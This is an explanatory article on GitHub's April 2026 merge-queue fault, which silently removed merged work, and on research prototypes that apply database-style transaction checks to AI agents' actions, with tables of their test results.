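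According to The Decoder's *Microsoft caught sneaking "Co-Authored-by Copilot" into VS Code commits*, a product manager proposed the faulty change, a principal engineer approved it in review although it had no description, and it merged immediately. The developer responsible later admitted the mistake and promised to restore the old default.

### The merge queue fault of April 23, 2026

A week after that change to VS Code, GitHub's merge queue began removing finished work from customers' main branches. The fault affected projects that used the queue with squash merging, which combines all of a pull request's commits into one new commit. When a group in the queue contained more than one pull request, a later merge could undo an earlier one, as well as older commits unrelated to the queue.

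The cause was new code for an unreleased feature, not AI agents. The code changed how the queue worked out the merge base. GitHub had meant to keep it switched off, but the switch did not cover all of it, according to the company's post-mortem, quoted by the technology news site The Stack. GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, called the problem an edge case that the company's tests had missed.

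The three-way merge rule shows how much damage a wrong base can do. In this simplified example, pull request 1 raises an online shop's delivery fee from 5 to 6 and lands first. Pull request 2 started from the old code and edits only the shop's emails, so its branch still has the old fee:

```
                          correct base    wrong base
merge base                   fee: 5         fee: 6
main                         fee: 6         fee: 6
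pull request 2               fee: 5         fee: 5
merged result                fee: 6         fee: 5
```

With the correct base, only main has changed the fee, so the merge keeps 6. The wrong base already includes pull request 1, so the other branch's fee of 5 looks like a deliberate edit, and the merge restores it. The merge produces no textual conflict because only one side seems to have changed the line.

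In database terms, this is a lost update. Write x for the fee, and treat each merge into main as a commit:

```
r1[x=5]  r2[x=5]  w1[x=6]  c1  w2[x=5]  c2
```

Under snapshot isolation, the first-committer-wins rule would have aborted transaction 2. The second pull request's author never touched the fee. But a Git commit stores the state of the whole project, so a program that builds the commit incorrectly can write old versions of files the author never edited.

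The most detailed public example is in *What Happens If a Merge Queue Builds on the Wrong Commit* by Trunk, which sells a competing merge queue and uses the incident to advertise it. The article describes a pull request whose reviewed diff added 29 lines and removed 34. The commit that landed added 245 lines and removed 1,137, most of them other people's finished work.

Trunk explains the mechanism a little differently. It says GitHub built the temporary branch from the point where the pull request branched off main, instead of from the latest main, and then made main match that temporary branch. Merging a pull request that was 50 commits behind removed those 50 commits' changes from main, so the losses were larger with older branches and in busier projects.

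In Trunk's account, the tests passed because the temporary branch, an old version of the project plus one reviewed change, was internally consistent. If a merge removes a feature along with its tests, no test is left to fail. The queue may well have tested exactly the code that landed, and the reviewer had approved a good change. The failure came from assuming that the reviewed diff and the landed change were the same.

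GitHub's status page, in GitHub's *Incident with Pull Requests* (2026), gives this timeline in Coordinated Universal Time:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:05 | The period of incorrect merges begins |
| 19:50 | GitHub announces that it is investigating "degraded performance" for pull requests |
| 19:58 | GitHub says it has found the cause and is reversing the change |
| 20:43 | The period of incorrect merges ends on the main service |
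| 21:18 | GitHub warns that some pull requests may have merged incorrectly, and says the fault is still present in a version for customers who need their data stored in a particular region |
| 21:43 | GitHub closes the incident |

More than five hours passed between the first bad merges and the explicit warning that code might be wrong. GitHub's automated monitoring did not notice the fault, because it watched whether the service was available and not whether merges were correct. Customers found it. Trunk says that teams noticed code missing from main, and GitHub began investigating after an increase in support requests. (A network fault also disrupted GitHub that afternoon from 16:03, but GitHub (2026) gives it a different cause and says that it left repositories unharmed.)

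The status page first listed both squash merges and rebases as affected. GitHub's chief technology officer, Vladimir Fedorov, later said the fault affected only squash merges, in 658 repositories and 2,092 pull requests. Daigle had earlier given a figure of 2,804 pull requests, which Fedorov explained was a deliberately cautious estimate. The Stack reported 2,092 affected projects, but that number refers to pull requests.

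Daigle compared his figure with the more than 4 million pull requests merged on GitHub that day, a share of about 0.07 percent. Gergely reports in *The Pulse* that Can Duruk, an engineer at Modal, an affected company, accused Daigle of choosing a huge denominator to make the damage look small. Most of those 4 million pull requests were never at risk, because they did not go through the queue as part of a squash-merged group. The failure rate among those that did would be a better measure of the fault, and it must have been higher.

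Fedorov wrote that no data was lost, since all the commits remained stored in Git. The fault can still be called a lost update, because the current code no longer included the old commits' changes, and anyone who deployed main or started new work from it got the damaged version. An agent that created a worktree from main that afternoon could have received a fully private copy of the code that was missing those changes.

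GitHub could not safely repair every repository automatically. It sent affected customers a list of bad commits and instructions for recovery. Gergely describes how engineers manually reverted the bad squash commit and reapplied the missing changes one at a time. Trunk says that teams it spoke to spent hours on this, and that one organization had dozens of bad commits for every team using GitHub's queue.

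The usual rules were not designed to catch this fault. Strict checks and merge queues test the combined code, but the tests passed. The rule that dismisses stale approvals compares the diff before the merge with the one the reviewer saw, and that diff had not changed. Since 2023, GitHub has compared manual merges with its own version, but this does not help when GitHub's version is wrong.

In Trunk's example, comparing the approved change with the new commit on main would have exposed the fault immediately after the merge. The reviewer had approved 63 added and removed lines, and the commit had 1,382. GitHub has promised new tests that check the contents of merged code across all the settings it supports.

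Trunk argues for using the temporary branches only for testing, then putting the pull request into main with an ordinary merge. That would have kept a mistake in a temporary branch from reaching customers' code. GitHub's queue merges the tested branch itself, which makes it easier to be sure that the tests ran on the code that landed. Under Trunk's design, the queue would also have to compare the files it tested with the files it merged.

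## Prototype systems that apply transaction rules to agents' work

Merge queues and approval rules check a finished change without a record of what the agent relied on while making it. In 2026, several research groups published prototypes that keep such a record and check it before the agent's work takes effect. Most are for agents that issue refunds, manage servers or write reports, but coding agents face the same problems.

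### When the rules change during a run

An agent depends on more than the files it edits. It also uses prompts, company policies, search indexes, tools and a model, and other people may update any of these while the agent is working or waiting for approval. In *BEGIN AI TRANSACTION*, Barzan Mozafari treats each update as a write by a concurrent transaction and asks which updates a run should be able to see. The paper defines four anomalies:

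| Anomaly | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic read skew | One run uses two versions of the same resource | An agent assesses half a list of suppliers under the old policy and half under the new one |
| Compatibility skew | A run combines versions that do not fit together | An agent searches an index made for a different model and gets the wrong documents, without an error |
| Context escape | Part of a run loses the versions it should have inherited | An agent working under the old policy starts a helper, which picks up the new one |
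| Merge skew | Two branches are each consistent, but the versions they used conflict | Two agents write parts of one website under different password policies |

The shortest history for merge skew has four steps. T is the whole run, a and b are its branches, and r means that a branch looks up a resource by name and receives a particular version:

```
fork_T(a, b)   r_a[policy=1]   r_b[policy=2]   merge_T(a, b)
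```

Suppose a company keeps its password policy outside the repository. The agent on branch a reads version 1, which requires at least 8 characters, and writes the sign-up page. The company then publishes version 2, which requires at least 12, and the agent on branch b reads it and writes the password-reset page. Each branch passes its own tests and Git merges them without conflicts, but people can now sign up with passwords that the reset page would reject.

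If a and b were separate transactions, this history would be serializable, because the result is the same as running a, publishing the new policy, and then running b. It counts as an anomaly because Mozafari treats both branches as parts of one run, which should have a single set of rules. In Jaffray's version of merge skew, one branch changes something the other relied on, whereas here neither branch changed the policy.

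### Three guarantees and four isolation levels

Three independent guarantees prevent these anomalies. Stability means that once a run has used a resource, it keeps getting the same version. Compatibility means that all the versions in use must satisfy the requirements their owners have declared, such as which model an index needs. Inheritance means that retries, resumed runs, helpers and branches keep the parent's versions and requirements, and that the system checks branches before merging them. The paper combines these guarantees into four levels:

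| Level | Stability | Compatibility | Inheritance | Anomalies still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Read Committed | No | No | No | All four |
| Repeatable Semantic Read | Yes | No | Yes | Compatibility skew, merge skew |
| Compatible Read | No | Yes | Yes | Semantic read skew, and merge skew over two versions of one resource |
| Semantic Snapshot Isolation | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |

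Neither of the two middle levels is stronger than the other. Mozafari suggests Compatible Read for a research assistant that needs fresh information, and Semantic Snapshot Isolation for a compliance report that needs one consistent basis.

The set of versions at the highest level can come from different moments, unlike a database snapshot. An old index still works with the old model that built it, while two versions available at the same time may be incompatible.

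With this stability, however, a run can finish under a policy that its owners have already replaced, perhaps because it was unsafe. The old version must also remain available; otherwise, the run must stop or continue with a weaker guarantee.

Even the highest level would not have prevented the problem with the two permission checks, because both agents could have used the same policy, model and tools throughout. The guarantees cover resources that a run only reads, and the paper leaves workflows that also change shared data to future work.

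### What SemIso adds, and how common the problem is

Mozafari's prototype, SemIso, works with LangGraph, an open-source framework for agents that can pause and resume. With each run's other data, SemIso saves a manifest that lists the resource versions the run has used and their requirements. When the run needs a new resource, SemIso chooses the newest version that fits the manifest. Before a merge, it combines the branches' manifests. If they conflict, it rejects the merge and keeps the parent's saved state so that the agents can redo the work.

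In tests that used a fixed schedule of updates to stage each of four anomalies, LangGraph's default behavior allowed all of them and SemIso prevented them all. A simpler method, which records the version of every resource at the start, also prevented all four. SemIso did better than this method only in another test, where the agent chose a tool partway through from options that nobody had listed in advance.

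The checks are fast. With 128 resources and 16 branches, 95 percent of lookups took 4.6 microseconds or less, and 95 percent of merge checks took 88.2 microseconds or less. In a smaller example, the manifest added 2,978 bytes to the saved state. These measurements exclude the overhead of keeping old models, indexes and tools available, which is probably much larger.

To see whether real projects are at risk, Mozafari examined the 100 most-starred public repositories containing Python code that runs on LangGraph. Of these, 54 had durable workflows, which could save their state and continue later. Four of the 54 (7.4 percent) combined such a workflow with a resource that could change during a run, and had no visible way to pin the resource's version.

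The audit shows that the conditions for these anomalies exist, but not that any anomaly happened. A company might pin the versions outside the repository. Popular public projects may differ from the private systems where most policies and approvals are found. With only four cases among the 54, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 18 percent, even if the 54 were a random sample.

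### When a change does not matter

A system that records everything an agent reads can stop the agent whenever any of it changes, but many changes are harmless. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares several commit guards, which are checks that run just before an agent's action takes effect.

Suppose an agent reads a small file, `release.yaml`, and decides to release a new version of an app. Releasing it is safe if the tests have passed and nobody has released it yet. Before the agent acts, someone edits the file:

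```
                 agent read    harmless edit    harmful edit
tests:           passed        passed           failed
released:        no            no               no
contact:         Ana           Ben              Ana
file version     17            18               18
```

The three main guards respond differently:

| Change before the release | Global guard: has anything changed? | Version guard: has this file changed? | Condition guard: is the release still safe? |
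|---|---|---|---|
| New contact in `release.yaml` | Block | Block | Allow |
| Failed tests in `release.yaml` | Block | Block | Block |
| An edit to an unrelated file | Block | Allow | Allow |

Software teams already use similar checks. GitHub's strict status checks resemble the global guard, because any merge into main leaves every other branch out of date. STORM's file versions work like the version guard. A merge queue is closest to the condition guard, with the project's tests as the conditions.

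Zheng and colleagues tested the guards on 16 operations in a PostgreSQL database, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting someone access. A script stood in for the agent, and a second program made any changes between the agent's read and its write. They tested each guard on 3,520 attempts. In 1,600 of them the change made the action unsafe, in another 1,600 the change was harmless, and in the remaining 320 nothing changed.

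| Guard | Unsafe writes, share of all attempts | Harmless changes blocked | Safe completions, share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Global | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Condition | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

The last column includes attempts where the second program had already produced the result the agent wanted.

The 80 percent figure follows from the test's design, in which 1,280 of the 1,600 harmless cases changed the same database row that the agent had read. The version guard blocked all of those and none of the others. In a separate test with random timing and 16 programs making changes, the version guard's needless blocks rose from 4.8 to 45.5 percent of attempts as the researchers raised the share of harmless changes from 10 to 70 percent. How much a condition guard helps therefore depends on how often the data changes in ways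 that don't matter, which these tests don't measure for real projects.

A serializable transaction safely completed as many actions as the condition guard, but its median time was 0.68 milliseconds, compared with 0.19 for the guard. It matched the guard's count because it began only after the agent had finished reasoning, then read the current row and checked the same conditions.

### Conditions that nobody wrote down

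The condition guard had a perfect score because the test used only dangers that its conditions covered. Zheng and colleagues then added five dangers that the conditions did not cover, such as granting access after an approval had expired or deleting a file that something else had just started to use. The condition guard let all five through in every trial.

The cruder guards did better here. Three of the dangers involved a change to the row the agent had read, so the global and version guards blocked them without knowing why the change mattered. The other two involved different tables, and all three guards missed them. (The global guard's counter did not cover those tables.)

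Adding the missing condition, a check for other uses of the file, only partly fixed the file deletion. The guard detected uses that were already committed. But if another transaction was still adding a use when the deletion began, the guard's snapshot did not include it, and the deletion went ahead in all 100 trials. The researchers fixed this by making both operations lock the file's row first, which works for the same reason as the shared record of permission checks.

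The version guard also works better when the program running the agent records which version was read than when the model reports it. The researchers collected 3,456 proposed actions from three small open models, and each action included the version number the model believed it had read. When the guard relied on that number, 4.9 percent of decisions led to unsafe writes, because the models sometimes gave a wrong number that happened to match the new version. There were no unsafe writes when the program recorded the number itself.

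An agent may try again after being blocked. In a test with four small models, where retrying was never safe, agents retried after 48.2 percent of blocks when they were told only that the version had changed and were given a possibly outdated copy of the data. The rate fell to 26.6 percent with current data, 5.2 percent when they were also told that a condition had failed, and 1.6 percent when they were told which condition.

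### Rechecking the reasons for an action

*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called ATR that links each condition to the facts behind it. In the paper's example, an agent proposes an £80 refund and waits for approval. The agent has read that the order arrived, the product is faulty, nobody has refunded it yet, and its own refund limit is £100.

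ATR records these facts with their versions, the conditions the refund depends on, and the links between them. When a fact changes, ATR follows the links and rechecks only the affected conditions. It also checks the versions of all the required facts just before the refund. There are four possible outcomes:

| Change while the agent waits | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The limit falls to £90 | Keep the refund |
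| The customer's display name changes | Update the name and keep the refund |
| The product turns out not to be faulty | Ask the agent to plan again |
| The limit falls to £50, or someone else issues the refund | Block the refund |

ATR then passes the versions it checked to the database, which accepts the refund only if they are still current. The database has to compare the version of every relevant record. In one test, the refund policy changed between ATR's check and the payment. All 100 refunds went through when the database compared only the order's version, but it rejected all 100 when it also compared the policy's version.

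ATR produced the expected outcome in all 210,000 runs of the main test, but the runs repeated only 15 cases. The developers also wrote the conditions and the expected answers from the same rules, so the result mainly shows that the program follows its instructions.

In a more informative test, Lyu and colleagues randomly deleted the only link between a critical fact and the action in 1, 5 or 10 percent of the unsafe cases. ATR then wrongly allowed 0.95, 5.05 and 9.97 percent of the unsafe cases, respectively, so nearly every missing link let an unsafe action through.

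He and Yu (2026), in *When AI Agents Commit*, try to avoid missing links by recording every value the agent receives, whether or not the agent turns out to need it. In their design, called TCT, trusted programs pass the agent all its inputs, including database results, documents, policies, approvals and saved memories, and record each value. At commit, TCT locks the relevant data and applies one of two rules. The strict rule, which the paper calls cognitive serializability, requires every recorded value to be unchanged. The weaker rule allows changes if the action meets a condition registered in advance, under the current data and policy. If the check fails, TCT cancels the action and the agent has to submit a new proposal.

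When a policy changes during a run, SemIso at its highest level lets the run continue under the old policy. TCT's strict rule instead rejects the action, while its weaker rule applies the new policy to it.

In a simulated purchasing system where inputs changed for 20 percent of transactions, 80.1 percent of all transactions committed under the strict rule and 92.8 percent under the weaker rule. The checks added an average of 3.22 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the seconds an agent's model takes to run.

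However, the paper contains an error that casts doubt on its safety results. In one of its 28 test cases, an agent orders goods worth 60 units while existing commitments rise from 20 to 45 and the limit falls from 100 to 80. He and Yu report that the weaker rule correctly accepted the order every time because 60 + 45 ≤ 80. But 60 + 45 is 105, which exceeds the new limit, so the system should have rejected the order. The mistake could be in the description or in the rule the prototype ran. If it is in the rule, the claim that TCT prevented every unsafe action is false.

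### Branches where only one agent wins

*Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes BranchFS, a file system that keeps only one of several concurrent pieces of work, so it doesn't need the checks above to decide whether they are compatible. BranchFS gives each agent a private branch of a directory and makes the original read-only while the branches exist. Each branch stores the files its agent changes and a marker for each file the agent deletes. The agent reads all other files from the original.

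When the first agent commits, BranchFS copies its changes into the original and invalidates all the other branches, even if they edited different files. This is much stricter than a database's first-committer-wins rule, so write skew between branches can't occur. If the two agents that removed the permission checks had used BranchFS, one of the checks would have survived.

BranchFS would have thrown away the losing agent's work, though, including any useful changes. It therefore suits several attempts at one task, such as three possible fixes for a bug, but not several tasks that a team needs to finish. It cannot yet merge branches. Its protection covers only the directory on one machine, so colleagues can still change the main branch on the server while the agents are working.

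On an ordinary computer, creating a branch took about 0.3 milliseconds whether the directory held 100 files or 10,000. Committing took about 0.3 milliseconds for 1 kilobyte of changes and 2.1 milliseconds for 1 megabyte. An agent can still reach unprotected files through a link that points outside the directory, and discarding a branch does not undo network requests. The paper also proposes an addition to Linux that would stop a losing branch's programs and keep one branch's programs from interfering with another's, but nobody had built it when the paper came out.

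*Cordon* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses effects outside the workspace. The system keeps an agent's file changes in a private copy and holds its messages and other outgoing actions in an outbox. It also tracks which results the agent used to produce each change or action. When the task ends, Cordon checks the changes and actions together, then releases or discards them all. This could stop an agent from emailing customers about a change that is later discarded. Cordon works only for actions that pass through it and that it can observe. It also cannot hold a message until the end of the task if the agent needs a reply before continuing.

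### Who declares the dependencies?

All of these designs need a record of what an agent's work depends on. Developers can list the dependencies, or a program can record what the agent reads. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) takes the second approach for agents that share data through a web server. The server logs everything an agent fetches and rejects the agent's write if any of that data has since changed. For example, an agent might read a shared design and write code for the database it specifies, while another agent changes the design to use a different database. The server would reject the first agent's code, even though nobody had listed the design as a dependency.

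The log misses data that the agent reuses from its context without fetching it again, so in Khan's main test only 26.1 percent of the references in a single step were visible to the server during that step. Keeping the log for the whole session captures many of the earlier reads. The exact share is uncertain because the researchers had to compare the log with the agents' own reports, which often listed data the agents had not used.

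The table compares the designs and applies each to the two agents that removed the permission checks.

| Design | Who declares the dependencies | What happens to an undeclared or unrecorded one | Would a permission check survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemIso | Owners of the prompts, indexes, policies and tools | Incompatible versions can be combined | No |
| Condition guard | Developers, as conditions for each action | The action goes ahead | Only if someone wrote the rule down |
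| ATR | Developers write the conditions; links can come from developers or from a record of inputs | The action goes ahead | Only if someone wrote the rule down |
| TCT, strict rule | Trusted programs record all inputs; developers register what each operation touches | The paper promises nothing | Yes, if the agent read the other file through those programs |
| S-Bus | Nobody; the server logs reads | The write goes ahead | Yes, if the server logged the read |
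| BranchFS | Nobody; any commit invalidates all other branches | Safe within the directory, unnoticed outside it | Yes, but one agent's work is lost |

Automatic records would protect the permission checks even if nobody had thought of the rule. But they would also stop agents over trivial edits, such as the new contact name in `release.yaml`. Declared conditions avoid those false alarms, but they fail silently when someone forgets to declare one.

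ATR has an option that combines the two. It can link an action to every input the agent received. If one of those inputs changes and no condition exists to judge the change, ATR makes the agent plan again or blocks the action. Forgetting to write a condition for an input then usually causes a needless delay instead of an unsafe action. ATR can still allow an unsafe action if an input has some conditions but not the one that matters. For example, if a developer had set ATR to check only that `web.py` still compiles, it would accept the version without the permission check.
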